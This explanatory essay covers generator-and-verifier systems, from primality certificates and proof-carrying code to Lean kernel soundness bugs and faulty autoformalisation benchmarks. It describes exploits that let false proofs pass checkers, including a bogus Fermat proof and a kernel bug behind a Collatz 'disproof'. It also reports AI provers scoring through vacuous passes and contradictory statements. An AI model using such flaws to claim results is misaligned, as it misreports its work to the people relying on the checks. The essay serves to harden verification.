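# Generator and verifier systems that accept an AI model's justification only when its evidence can be checked

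## What it means to separate a generator from a verifier

A generator and verifier system splits the work of answering a question between two components. The generator produces an answer and whatever supports it. The verifier, which had no part in producing the answer, decides whether to accept it. The idea is older than modern AI. Mathematicians built programs to check proofs in the late 1960s, and computer scientists later applied the same idea to software from untrusted sources. Language models have renewed interest in it because they can write a fluent reason for almost any answer, right or wrong. Some recent systems therefore accept a model's claim only when it comes with evidence a separate program can check.

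### The parts of the system

An office that refunds travel expenses has nearly all the parts of a generator and verifier system. Suppose an employee claims £42 for a taxi on 3 March. The employee is the *generator*, the model or agent that produces an answer and the reasons for it, and whose word alone is not enough for the answer to be accepted. The clerk is the *verifier*, the separate component that decides whether to accept the claim. The employee's explanation, "The trains were on strike and I was late", is the *justification*, meaning whatever the generator says in support of its answer before anything has been checked. The *checkable evidence* is the charge on the company card, which the clerk looks up at the bank. Such evidence must be something the verifier can fetch, run or recompute without relying on the generator's word, so a receipt the employee typed at home would not count.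 The transaction number that leads the clerk to the right charge is a *locator*.

*Binding* ties one exact claim to one exact piece of evidence, so that nobody can swap the evidence or leave it out. Without a matching date, amount and payee, one taxi ride could support three refunds. The clerk also needs a *specification*, a statement of what the evidence has to show. The bank's record can meet the specification "the card paid a taxi firm £42 on 3 March", but it can't show that "the trip was necessary".

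*Soundness* means that the verifier never accepts a false claim, so a sound clerk never refunds an invented trip. A clerk who refuses every claim is sound but useless. *Completeness* means that every true claim has evidence the verifier would accept. A parking meter that takes coins and prints no ticket breaks completeness, because the expense was real but left no record. Both properties depend on the *trusted base*, which is everything that must work correctly for an acceptance to mean anything, such as the bank's records, the clerk's screen and the clerk. In computer security, this is called the "trusted computing base". "Trusted" here means that people have no choice but to trust it, which is a good reason to keep it small.

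A system *fails closed* if it treats a claim as unaccepted whenever the check on that claim is missing, broken or undecided. For example, if a refund has to be checked on the bank's website and the site is down, the system doesn't issue the refund that day. This is easier to describe than to program. *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures*, by Bowers and Ludäscher, includes a dialogue in which an AI system maps the arguments in four Supreme Court briefs and then writes a script to check the map. One part of the script should confirm that the attacks between arguments respect the order in which the briefs were filed. The loop reads each brief's label, compares nothing, and prints that temporal consistency is verified. This is a *vacuous pass*, in which a check accepts a claim without making the intended comparison.

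### A composite number and a prime

For example, the claim "391 is composite" means that 391 is the product of two whole numbers greater than 1. The generator sends 17 and 23 as evidence. The verifier confirms that both exceed 1, multiplies them, gets 391 and accepts the claim.

Suppose the generator also sends a paragraph explaining that 391 is 9 less than 400, so it equals 20² − 3², which factors as (20 − 3)(20 + 3). The explanation is correct, but it adds nothing to the check. The product is 391 whether the explanation is elegant, nonsense or missing, and no explanation can make two such factors multiply to 397.

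Even a verifier this small can be unsound if it omits a check. If it doesn't test that both factors exceed 1, it will accept 1 × 397 as proof that 397 is composite, though 397 is prime. If it multiplies the factors but doesn't compare the product with the number in the claim, the generator can send 13 and 29, and the verifier will accept the same false claim even though their product is 377.

"397 is prime" is a harder kind of claim because it asserts that 397 has no divisor between 1 and itself, which no single example can establish. The verifier could check this itself with eight divisions, by 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19, because if 397 had such a divisor, it would have a prime one below its square root, which is just under 20. But then the generator would have contributed nothing. The PrimePages entry *certificate of primality* explains that trial division yields a certificate for a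 composite number but none for a prime, because anyone checking the prime has to repeat all the divisions.

Pratt (1975), in *Every Prime Has a Succinct Certificate*, found a way around this: replace the absence with some other thing whose presence implies it. For 397 the generator can send the number 5 and the factorisation 396 = 2² × 3² × 11. The verifier then computes four remainders on division by 397:

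- 5³⁹⁶ leaves 1
- 5¹⁹⁸ leaves 396
- 5¹³² leaves 362
- 5³⁶ leaves 290

The smaller exponents are 396 divided by 2, by 3 and by 11. None of them gives 1, so the powers of 5 cannot return to 1 before the 396th. They must therefore run through 396 different remainders, which are all the numbers from 1 to 396. Each of these can be multiplied by some number to leave a remainder of 1, which would be impossible if it shared a factor with 397. So no number between 1 and 397 divides 397.

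The verifier also has to know that 2, 3 and 11 are prime, so the certificate contains smaller certificates for them. The full certificate takes twenty lines in Pratt's system, while checking the factors of 391 takes one multiplication. Pratt proved that a certificate for a prime *p* never needs more than 4 log₂ *p* lines, which is 34 for 397. This limit grows with the number of digits, so even very large primes have manageable certificates.

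The evidence about 397 is longer than the evidence about 391, and it also requires more trust. Anyone who can multiply can accept the evidence about 391. Accepting the evidence about 397 also requires accepting a theorem about powers and remainders, which becomes part of the trusted base. Claims that something does not exist tend to work this way, because the verifier must either search every possibility or rely on a theorem.

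### Why a small verifier can police a large generator

According to Pratt, Frank Cole showed at a 1903 meeting of the American Mathematical Society that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is composite. He had spent "three years of Sundays" finding the factors, but he convinced the audience in a few minutes, without speaking, by writing out the multiplication of 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287.

Separating the generator from the verifier can be useful because checking a justification can take much less work than finding one. The generator can be huge, opaque and unreliable, since people only have to understand the verifier, which can be short. When checking takes as much work as finding, the separation provides a second opinion but doubles the work.

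*An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011) gives an example from ordinary software. LEDA, a library of algorithms, included a test for planar graphs, which are networks that can be drawn on paper without crossing lines. In 1993 a researcher sent its developers, Mehlhorn and Näher, a graph that the program had declared non-planar, together with a drawing of it without crossings. They took some days to find the bug, and concluded that the program should not return only a yes or no. It now returns a drawing when the answer is yes. When the answer is no, it points to one of two small patterns inside the graph. A theorem guarantees that every non-planar graph contains at least one of these patterns and that no planar graph contains either. The program may still have bugs, but a user who checks its evidence will not believe a wrong answer.

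Short verifiers can have bugs too. Alkassar and colleagues describe a checker for a matching problem, in which the task is to pair off as many members of a network as possible with nobody in two pairs. An earlier published version of the checker, a very short program written by experts in checking, didn't test whether anybody was in two pairs. To rule out such bugs, Alkassar and colleagues used formal tools to prove the checker correct. This was feasible for the checker but not for the complex algorithm whose output it checks.

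### Proof checkers

The Dutch mathematician N.G. de Bruijn began work around 1967 on Automath, a language for writing mathematics so explicitly that a computer could check every step. According to Eindhoven University of Technology's *About Automath*, it was the first large project to verify mathematics automatically, and its test was an entire textbook, Edmund Landau's *Grundlagen der Analysis*. The software checked proofs but did not look for them. In *Checking Mathematics with Computer Assistance*, de Bruijn compares a program that finds proofs to a professor, who picks the topics, and a program that checks them to a student, who must work through whatever is presented.

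Under the "de Bruijn criterion", a system stores each proof in full, in its lowest-level form, so that a small independent program can recheck it. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, describes the advantage as letting someone who absolutely distrusts the proof write the checker.

Full proofs take up a lot of memory, which was already a problem in 1972 for LCF (Logic for Computable Functions), Robin Milner's proof checker at Stanford. For its successor in Edinburgh, Milner had the system keep theorems and discard their proofs. Gordon's *From LCF to HOL* compares this to a lecturer wiping a small blackboard as he goes. A restriction in the programming language made this safe: "theorem" was a protected data type, and only the rules of inference could create a value of that type. Users could write any search program, however buggy, but it could produce a theorem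 only by going through the rules. Because the proofs are discarded, an outsider can't recheck them and has to trust the *kernel*, the small core that holds the rules.

A kernel usually deserves a lot of trust, but not unlimited trust. Gordon reports that everyone thought the rules for introducing definitions in HOL, a descendant of LCF, were obviously correct until Mark Saaltink and Roger Jones independently noticed that the rules allowed contradictions.

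*How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (Pollack, 1997) splits belief in a formal proof into two questions. The first, "Is it a theorem?", is whether every step follows the rules, which a machine can check. The second, "What theorem is it?", is whether the formal statement means what people say it means. No machine can answer that, because one side of the comparison is informal. A human has to read the statement, the definitions behind it and the assumptions, though not the proof. This match between the formal statement and its claimed meaning is *statement fidelity*, and even a bug-free kernel can't guarantee it.

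### Proof-carrying code

Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, applied proof checking from mathematics to hostile software. An operating system's kernel (a different kernel, the core that controls the machine) sometimes has to run small routines for ordinary applications. One example is a packet filter, which checks each incoming network packet to decide whether the application wants it. A filter runs fast inside the kernel, but one bad write to memory could wreck the whole system. The standard protection was to interpret the filter and check each step as it ran, which is slow. Necula and Lee wanted the filter's producer to prove the filter safe before it ran.

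The host starts by publishing a safety policy. For packet filters it has four rules:

1. Read only from the packet and a small scratch memory.
2. Write only to the scratch memory.
3. Jump only forwards.
4. Leave the reserved registers alone.

The policy also states what the host guarantees when it calls the filter, for instance that the packet is at least 64 bytes long and that every aligned eight-byte word in it is readable.

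The producer writes the filter in machine-level code. A tool works backwards from the last instruction and collects the conditions that must hold for each memory access to be legal. If the filter loads the eight bytes at offset 8 in the packet, the tool adds the condition that this address is readable. The tool outputs a single logical formula, the *safety predicate*, which states that all the collected conditions hold whenever the host's guarantees hold. The producer then has to prove this formula. The proof for the load at offset 8 is short. The packet has at least 64 bytes, and offset 8 is below 64 and a multiple of 8, so the guarantee covers the address. Necula and Lee used a theorem prover that they called a toy, and it took 5 to 10 seconds per filter when it did not get stuck.

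The producer ships the code and the proof together. The host extracts the code, computes the safety predicate itself instead of accepting the producer's copy, and checks that the enclosed proof proves exactly that predicate. This check binds the proof to the code. If an attacker alters the code, the predicate will almost always change and the old proof will no longer fit. If the attacker alters both so that they fit again, the new code also obeys the policy, so the host is no worse off.

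The checker was about five pages of C. Each of four test filters had to be validated only once, which took between 0.78 and 2.35 milliseconds, and the code then ran with no further checks. Interpreted filters were about ten times slower. For one of the filters, the time saved made up for the time spent checking the proof after 1,200 packets, on a network that carried about 1,000 packets a second.

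Once the host has accepted a filter, it can rely on the filter not to damage the kernel, provided that the proof rules, the checker and the program that computes the predicate are right. Necula and Lee set out to prove this safety property, and they did. The proof doesn't show that the filter works, because the policy sets no condition on the filter's result. A filter that throws away every packet would pass.

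### Why a model's reasons are not evidence

A language model often justifies its answer without being asked, but that justification shouldn't count as even weak proof, because it comes from the same source as the answer. De Bruijn answered a similar question long before chatbots, when people asked whether a checking system could vouch for itself. He said that if a storyteller adds, in the same convincing tone, that the story is certainly true, the listener has learned nothing new and should ask somebody else.

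Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, measured how much the storyteller's tone is worth. They showed raters a question and a model's answer, with or without the model's justification, and asked whether the answer was right. Their score, *v*_bal, is the accuracy of raters who have seen the justification, averaged over four equally weighted groups:

*v*_bal = ¼ (*v*_FP + *v*_TN + *v*_FN + *v*_TP)

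The groups are the wrong answers that raters, without the justification, had accepted (FP) or rejected (TN), and the right answers they had rejected (FN) or accepted (TP). The weighting matters because when a model is right 90% of the time, a rater who accepts every answer is also right 90% of the time. That rater gets 0.5 on *v*_bal, the same as guessing.

In the human part of the study, 19 undergraduates judged answers to 40 competition-style mathematics problems. They were right 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% of the time with them. The difference is about four judgments out of 152, far too few to show that justifications do harm, but there is no sign that they help. Language models acting as raters improved from 55.0% to 84.8% accuracy when they saw the justification. But the same models did about as well, at 85.0%, when they had room to reason for themselves and saw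 no justification.

More capable models did not write more useful justifications. Across seven models and five benchmarks, the most accurate models tended to have the lowest *v*_bal, mostly because raters missed their wrong answers. Training one small open model on preferences between responses similarly lowered its score on initially accepted wrong answers in grade-school arithmetic, from 0.717 to 0.602. Zhu and colleagues suggest that polish makes errors harder to see. That seems plausible, but a stronger model's remaining mistakes may also be on harder questions, and the comparison does not separate the two explanations. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about the newest models.

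Zhu and colleagues also tried to repair the justifications. Rewriting them to be simpler, more professional or better structured lowered the score on the arithmetic benchmark for every model tested, while bringing in outside information raised it. On factual questions, having a stronger model check each claim in the justification and mark the doubtful ones raised the score by between 0.026 and 0.086. In mathematics, a comparison with other attempts at the same problem raised it by between 0.024 and 0.083. The same comparison gave no consistent gain on factual questions, where several attempts can contain the same false claim.

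Philosophers of science have long distinguished the context of discovery (how somebody arrived at a result) from the context of justification (what entitles anyone to accept it). Bowers and Ludäscher adopt this distinction as an engineering rule for AI. In one of their dialogues, a user asks Claude, Anthropic's language model, whether 474,397,531 is prime. The model runs a program that tries every divisor up to about 21,781 and answers yes, so a sceptic must either trust the model's code or redo the work. When pressed, the model produces a Pratt certificate, which consists of the factorisation of the preceding number, 474,397,530, as 2 × 3 × 5 × 251³ and a witness, 46,305,020. The sceptic can check this certificate with modest arithmetic. Finally, the model writes a formal proof for Lean, a modern proof checker with a small kernel. Neither check depends on whether the model found the certificate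 or the proof by insight, memory or luck.

### Certificates around a language model

Most of what people ask a language model lacks the exact specifications that primes and packet filters have. In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, Koomullil (2026) therefore leaves the model unverified and proves properties of the computations around it. He draws a "trust boundary" with the model on one side. Wherever the model's output becomes structured, such as a list of scored claims or a proposed action, a program on the other side issues a certificate that Lean can check.

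One of Koomullil's examples is a medical tool that breaks a recommendation into separate claims and reports 95% support. One of the claims, that a patient's kidney function is within a drug's permitted range, contradicts the drug label that the tool itself retrieved. A score that counts only support misses this contradiction, so Koomullil's certificate also adds up the weight of the contradicted claims and blocks the answer when the total exceeds a threshold. A Lean proof shows that the gate applies this rule correctly. A language model still judges whether a given sentence contradicts a given label, and the certificate lists that judgment as a named assumption. Koomullil calls this approach computational verification. He does not attempt semantic verification, which would establish that the medical advice is right.

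Koomullil tested this gate on a public question-answering benchmark, where it caught every contradiction he had planted and wrongly blocked 6.4% of the answers it should have passed. A baseline that used text similarity wrongly blocked 26.6% at the same catch rate. He had revised the hypotheses over several versions of the protocol, so the figure deserves some caution. He also acknowledges that the gate passes a model error that agrees with a corrupted set of documents.

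His test on agents is more instructive. The model only proposes actions on a file system, and a small checked program permits an action if it meets formal preconditions. The program blocked 67% of the unsafe actions he injected, short of his 95% target, while a list of forbidden patterns blocked 28%. It raised no false alarms on the harmless deletions he included. The remaining third of the unsafe actions met every precondition he had written, so they got through because the preconditions were incomplete, not because a proof was flawed.

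## Mathematical proofs checked by the Lean kernel

Verification is easier in mathematics than in Koomullil's file system because the theorem itself is the specification, and a proof either establishes it or doesn't. This makes formal proof the strictest working version of the split between generator and verifier, and AI companies now use it for their biggest mathematical results. Most of that work uses Lean, a programming language and proof assistant (software for writing formal mathematics that a computer can check). Leonardo de Moura created Lean in 2013. The non-profit Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO) has led its development since 2023, according to its *About* page.

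### What the kernel does with a proof

In Lean, a statement is a type, in the programmer's sense of a kind of data, and a proof is a piece of data of that type. For example, a proof of "if A and B, then B and A" is a function that takes a pair, a proof of A and a proof of B, and returns them in the opposite order. The kernel works out the type of the result and checks it against the type the theorem requires. If the function returned the pair unswapped, the result would have type "A and B" instead of "B and A", and the kernel would reject the proof. A proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is the same kind of object, but much larger.

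People rarely write these objects, called proof terms, by hand. They write *tactics*, which are commands such as "simplify this" or "find a library theorem that fits", and the tactics build the term. According to Lean's documentation, the kernel "does nothing other than check proof terms", so a bug in a tactic can't make a false theorem pass. When a language model writes the tactics, it may guess, copy or try repeatedly, but the kernel receives only the finished term, so nobody has to trust the program that searched for the proof.

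Unlike Milner's Edinburgh LCF, Lean also stores the proof term, so anyone who distrusts the official kernel can check the same proof with a different one.

The kernel should never accept a proof of the statement called False, because every other statement follows from it. A *soundness bug* is a fault that lets the kernel accept such a proof, and therefore a proof of anything. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), an account of a large collaboration in Lean, describes such bugs as "rare but not entirely non-existent", which was a fair description until the summer of 2026.

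### How much depends on it

In June 2026, Lean had more than 250,000 installations, and over 9,000 software repositories depended on it (Lean, 2026). In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and formulated its results fully in Lean. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) describes a parallel effort by the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who released three results with Lean-verified proofs but held back another because its verification hadn't finished. The same month, Anthropic announced a Lean formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem.

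No referee will read proofs of this size line by line, so a faulty check may go unnoticed.

### The official ladder of checks

Lean's reference manual lists four checks of increasing strictness. The check a user needs depends on whether the proof is "honest", meaning that it may contain mistakes, or "malicious", meaning that it may be an attempt to trick the reader or exploit a bug. The manual's definition of "malicious" includes unreviewed AI-generated proofs. A model can exploit a bug without bad intentions, because a search that runs until something passes can find a flaw in the checker as easily as a valid proof.

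For everyday checking, the editor shows a pair of blue ticks beside a theorem when the kernel has accepted a proof of it from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. This rules out unfinished proofs, accidental bugs in tactics, and direct use of *sorry*, the placeholder that Lean users write where a proof is missing. But the ticks cover only that theorem, so they still appear if its proof relies on a lemma whose own proof is *sorry*. The user also has to assume that nobody has put a false axiom in an imported library.

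Printing the list of axioms a theorem depends on reveals both placeholders and added assumptions. Lean turns each *sorry* into an axiom, so a placeholder appears in the list even if it is in an earlier result that the proof uses. An ordinary proof depends on at most three axioms: that equivalent statements are equal, the axiom of choice, and a rule for treating equivalent objects as one. Any other axiom in the list needs an explanation. The user still has to trust whoever wrote the libraries, because a Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean builds it, and these can add theorems to Lean's records without the kernel checking them.

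The third check, lean4checker, catches that kind of tampering. It reads the compiled files in which Lean stores proofs and replays their contents through the kernel, so a theorem that was added without a kernel check now has to pass one. It assumes that the files are well formed and that building them hasn't already compromised the computer.

Hanson (2026), in *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*, showed in January how much depends on the files being well formed. He posted a short, bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that put a malformed number in the computer's memory, and the kernel's fast arithmetic then accepted two contradictory comparisons. The axiom list looked normal, and both lean4checker and *SafeVerify* passed the file. SafeVerify is a community tool for comparing submitted proofs with a specification, and a website offering play-money bounties for proofs was using it.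 It did test for the unsafe definitions that make this exploit possible, but only after a replay step had already dropped them. Its maintainer moved the test ahead of the replay that night.

Comparator, the strictest of the four, rejected Hanson's file. Rute (2025) had asked for an officially supported judge of this kind, since the existing tools were unofficial and might rely on buggy parts. To use comparator, somebody writes the theorem's statement in a trusted file, the "challenge", and the solver supplies the proof in another. *Comparator* then works as follows:

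1. It builds both files in a sandbox, which restricts what their code can do to the computer.
2. It exports the results to a simple format that it can read back safely.
3. It confirms that the solver's theorem, and every definition in its statement, match the challenge.
4. It confirms that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
5. It replays the exported proof through the kernel.

The third step ties the evidence to the claim. The second step stopped Hanson, because the export wrote his malformed number as an ordinary one, which removed the contradiction. Henrik Böving, who worked on comparator, explained in the same discussion that everyday Lean takes shortcuts for speed on the assumption that its user means well. A judge of hostile proofs can't rely on that assumption and has to treat even the compiled files as an attack.

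Comparator still depends on the consistency of Lean's logic, the correctness of the kernel, the sandbox and comparator's own code, and a challenge file that states the intended theorem. The user also must not have compiled the solver's file beforehand, since doing so could have altered the challenge. If the challenge leaves a definition for the solver to fill in, someone has to read what the solver wrote. Suppose the task is to supply a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, and the intended answer is either "true" or "false". The solver can supply the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the equivalence trivial to prove, and comparator will accept it.

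### Trusting compiled code

Some proofs contain a long calculation, such as checking thousands of cases. The kernel can do the calculation, but slowly. The Lean command native_decide instead compiles the calculation to machine code, runs it, and gives the kernel the result as an axiom. The trusted base then includes the kernel, the whole compiler, and every fast routine that a library author has substituted for a slower definition. Each substitute must match the original on every input, including inputs nobody would use.

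While trying out a code-review tool with OpenAI's GPT-5.6, the security company Trail of Bits found a Lean routine whose compiled code didn't match its logical definition. The routine, described in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, cuts a piece out of a string of text. If the starting position is extremely large, the logical definition gives an empty string, but the compiled code returned the entire string. Lean could therefore prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and with that contradiction it could prove Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, compared with 13 million in Anthropic's formalisation.

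The blue ticks appeared beside this proof as well, but the axiom list revealed its reliance on native_decide, which had added an entry. Lean's developers merged a fix for the underlying memory fault about three hours after the report, and fixed the remaining disagreement within five days. The kernel had accepted the compiler's result without checking it, as native_decide requires, so this was not a kernel bug. lean4checker and comparator can't recheck such proofs because they have no access to the compiler, so proofs that need that level of checking can't use native_decide.

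### The apply? bug

A kernel also offers no protection if the proof never reaches it. The tactic `apply?` searches the library for a theorem that might finish a proof. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, it could leave a placeholder while a second fault suppressed the usual warning. Lean then reported success for a theorem that never passed the ordinary kernel check.

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, found this failure in at least three proofs claimed by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a theorem-proving model. One was for a problem in miniF2F, a standard benchmark, and two came from a smaller version of the model on PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems. All three were vacuous passes, and training a prover for a high score rewards finding more of them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues don't think comparator addresses this bug, but its published steps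 suggest that it should, since the final replay needs a finished theorem.

An axiom audit is an easy precaution. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) ran its experiments on Lean 4.15.0, which predates the fix, and audited every successfully compiled proof from three AI provers. The audit found no hidden placeholders in the proofs from two of them, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B.

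### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the conjecture is false. The proof contained no placeholders, and it was accepted by both Lean's kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda, the main independent checker.

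The proof was wrong, and de Moura explained why in a postmortem that skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The fault was in the kernel's handling of inductive types, which a user defines by listing the ways to build their members. For example, a tree might be a node that holds a list of smaller trees. Here the new type appears inside another type, the list, and the kernel handles this nesting by generating an auxiliary type. Some outer types take a parameter that appears nowhere in the data they hold, which de Moura calls a phantom parameter. The kernel dropped this parameter when it generated the auxiliary type, so it never checked what the proof had put there. An expression of the wrong type in that position was enough to derive False.

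This bug would not have appeared in ordinary use, because Lean's front end checks those arguments before the kernel receives them. Exploiting it takes a program that sends the definition straight to the kernel. According to the notice for Lean 4.32.2 (2026), Comparator did not protect against this. The export preserved the faulty definition, and the replay used the same kernel, which still lacked the check.

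Nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote separately in Rust, should have rejected the proof because it checks the spot that the official kernel skipped. But older versions had an unrelated bug. When an expression extracts a field from a structured value, it names the value's type, and these versions didn't verify that name. Kumar's proof put an expression that exploited this bug in the spot that the official kernel skipped. Jeremy Chen had independently reported the nanoda bug, and nanoda had a fix a week before anyone reported the Lean bug, so only users with an old copy of nanoda were exposed.

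Kumar believes this timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix for Lean, suggested that both bugs were found around the same time because models strong enough to find them had just become available.

Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's proof to a short proof of False and reported it on 28 July. The Lean team pushed a fix an hour later that makes the kernel check the arguments it had been skipping. They released a patched version the same day.

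Paulson, a co-creator of the rival proof assistant Isabelle, responded with *Why is it all in the kernel?* on his blog Machine Logic. He wrote that he wasn't gloating, because Isabelle has had soundness bugs too and might have a monstrous one tomorrow. His question about the design is fair. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for inductive types, including nested ones, which make it larger and leave more room for bugs. In Isabelle's main logic, code outside the kernel builds these types from simpler rules, so a mistake in the construction normally ends in a failed proof.

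### Whether several checkers solve the problem

De Moura concluded that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the false proof needed a different bug in each of two programs. There is also near consensus on using this check for important results. *ProofVMM* (2026) summarises Kevin Buzzard's criteria for headline proofs, which include passing an independent kernel.

The argument for using two unrelated checkers is very strong for accidental errors, because a faulty proof with a small chance of getting past each checker has only a tiny chance of getting past both. But someone deliberately searching for bugs doesn't encounter them at random. The searcher needs one bug in each checker and a proof that triggers both, and Kumar's proof shows that this is possible.

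The multiplication also assumes that the checkers fail independently, and the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site for Lean checkers, gives some evidence that they don't. In late November 2026 it listed 36 checkers, including ones written in COBOL, Fortran and TeX, and ran them on 97 invalid proofs. Fifteen rejected all 97, including the official kernel and nanoda. Twelve declined or failed to finish some tests but accepted nothing invalid, and nine accepted at least one invalid proof. Six of those nine accepted the same invalid proof, and judging by their names, the six come from four separate projects.

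Those six are minor checkers that nobody should rely on to verify a theorem. The better-known lean4lean, which also had the Collatz bug, raises a similar worry. Its page in the Arena, *Checker "lean4lean"*, says that it derives directly from the official kernel and is "not really an independent implementation".

A perfect score also doesn't rule out other faults, because the tests cover only faults that somebody has thought of. One of them, *Test "nat-rec-rules"*, records an old failure of nanoda, a fully separate checker written in another language. A checker is supposed to derive certain computation rules and compare them with the rules in the file. Nanoda compared the file's rules with themselves, so they always matched, and it accepted the test's false proof until its developers fixed the fault.

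AI models have become good at finding faults that no test suite covers. On 22 July, three days before the Collatz repository appeared, Lean 4.32.1 (2026) fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting it required hostile code in the same process as the kernel, so comparator users were safe. In August, the release notes for Lean 4.33.0 (2026) listed three more soundness fixes. One was for a bug that affected comparator users unless they also ran a checker such as nanoda. In September, Lean 4.34.0 (2026) fixed another three soundness bugs, all found through adversarial testing by AI. OpenAI reported these three, according to *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026), and one of its agents used one to produce two different proofs of False.

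Together with the Collatz bug, this makes about eight soundness bugs in under eight weeks. This rate probably reflects better searching more than a worse kernel. Besides fixing bugs, the developers have started closing off places where others might be. By default, Lean's kernel now rejects numbers that take up more than 128 megabytes, which keeps its arithmetic in a well-tested range.

Fixing bugs in the Lean kernel cannot show that none remain. The claim that the kernel never accepts a proof of False is a Π₁ statement, which means it asserts that every one of infinitely many cases passes a mechanical test. A single accepted proof of False would refute the claim, but no finite number of passed tests can prove it. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* gives three ways to handle this: check the proof again with an independent verifier, prove the kernel correct in some further theory, or keep the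 kernel small enough for people to inspect. Even with a perfect kernel, the consistency of Lean's logic would remain an assumption.

For now, running comparator with an up-to-date nanoda is clearly better than relying on either kernel alone, and it would have stopped the Collatz proof. The remaining risk is a proof that combines undiscovered bugs in both kernels. Because Lean stores its proofs, people can expose such a proof later by rerunning it on repaired checkers. The Arena reruns some large proofs whenever its checkers change. One is a 1.5-gigabyte file called "navier-stokes-euler", whose name suggests it belongs to the September results. Of the 36 checkers, 27 accept it, eight decline it or fail to finish, and lean4lean rejects it. Lean4lean also rejects six other proofs that the Arena classes as valid, so the fault is probably in the checker.

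## Valid proofs of the wrong statement

A kernel with no bugs can still accept a worthless proof. A problem from the 1964 Putnam competition for undergraduates is to find how many regions *n* great circles cut a sphere into when no three of them cross at the same point. The answer is *n*² − *n* + 2. *SFT-GRPO Data Overlap as a Post-Training Hyperparameter for Autoformalization* (2026), a study of how to train models to translate mathematics into Lean, includes one model's translation of this problem, which states only that *n*² − *n* + 2 = *n*² − *n* + 2 for every positive whole number *n*. The translation leaves out the sphere and the circles, but Lean compiles it, and proving it takes one step because everything equals itself.

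Mathematicians call this translation *formalisation*, or *autoformalisation* when a program does it. The kernel receives only the translation, so it can't check statement fidelity, which is whether the translation matches the original question. This matters more now that a model can write both the statement and the proof before anyone reads either.

### How translations go wrong

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman found the `apply?` failures during a larger audit, mostly of statements. They ran automatic checks on 13 published variants of five benchmarks, which are collections of problems with a Lean statement for each. The checks covered about 10,000 problems in all and produced 4,833 findings. A machine could certify the defect in 398 of these, for example by showing that the statement is false or that its assumptions contradict each other.

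Leaving out a condition can make a true theorem false. One competition problem is to prove that the line segments joining every pair of 997 points in the plane have at least 1,991 different midpoints. An early Lean version didn't require the 997 points to be different. If they are all in the same place, there is only one midpoint, so no prover could have proved the statement until somebody corrected it.

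The audit's main example of a missing condition, a textbook exercise on linear maps, is less convincing. The Lean version omits the condition that the vector space is finite-dimensional. Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that the result needs this condition, but it doesn't. Given the axiom of choice, which Lean's mathematical library uses, the same argument works in any vector space, so the Lean statement is a true and more general version of the exercise.

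Other translations omit part of the problem. In one problem from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad, contestants had to prove an inequality about the sides of a triangle and determine when equality holds. Several versions of the miniF2F benchmark include only the inequality, so a prover gets full credit without doing the second part.

Some errors come from Lean's arithmetic. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtraction stops at zero and 2 − 3 is 0. One problem asks on which day *t*, from 1 to 6, the formula *t*² − 12*t* + 180 equals 160. The answer is day 2, because 4 − 24 + 180 = 160. But with natural numbers, 4 − 24 is 0. The formula then gives 180 on all six days, so the Lean version of the correct answer is false. Lean's library also defines division by zero and the square root of a negative number as zero. These conventions are convenient for people who know them,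 but a translator who forgets them can change a problem without any error message.

Some formal statements contain contradictory assumptions, from which anything can be proved. One problem concerns an infinite repeating word with minimal period *N*, the shortest nonzero shift that leaves the word unchanged. The Lean version expressed this as "no number smaller than *N* is a period". But that includes zero, which is a period because shifting a word by zero places leaves it unchanged. A model found this contradiction and used it to prove the theorem in a few lines, with no reasoning about words. The proof was valid, so the kernel correctly accepted it. The statement needed two more symbols to require that the smaller number be above zero.

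### What the audit's numbers mean

Dividing 4,833 by 10,000 does not show that half of all benchmark problems are broken, because the 13 variants include copies and revisions of the same benchmark. MiniF2F appears seven times, and two of those entries contain the same statements sorted into different groups, so a single fault can count several times.

Most findings are also warnings, not established defects. For instance, when a statement contains *a* − *b*, the checker tries to prove from the assumptions that *b* is no larger than *a*, and warns if it can't. Ammanamanchi and colleagues labelled 55 such warnings by hand and found 42 real problems and 13 false alarms. The certified defects are more certain, but about half seem to be of one kind in one benchmark, ProverBench, whose files assert 199 facts as axioms. A solver could cite these axioms instead of proving anything.

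On the other hand, the automatic checks can't detect when a translation has dropped half of the question, so the count also misses some faults. The audit is good evidence that bad statements are common in these benchmarks, but it doesn't provide an error rate.

Faulty statements can raise or lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements with certified defects and gave both versions to two small provers. Neither prover solved any of the originals, which were impossible to prove. After the corrections, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. Weakened statements raise scores instead, and pass rates fell when the provers attempted a repaired version of ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics. The two effects can partly cancel out, so a plausible overall score does not show that the statements are sound.

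### When the prover writes the statement

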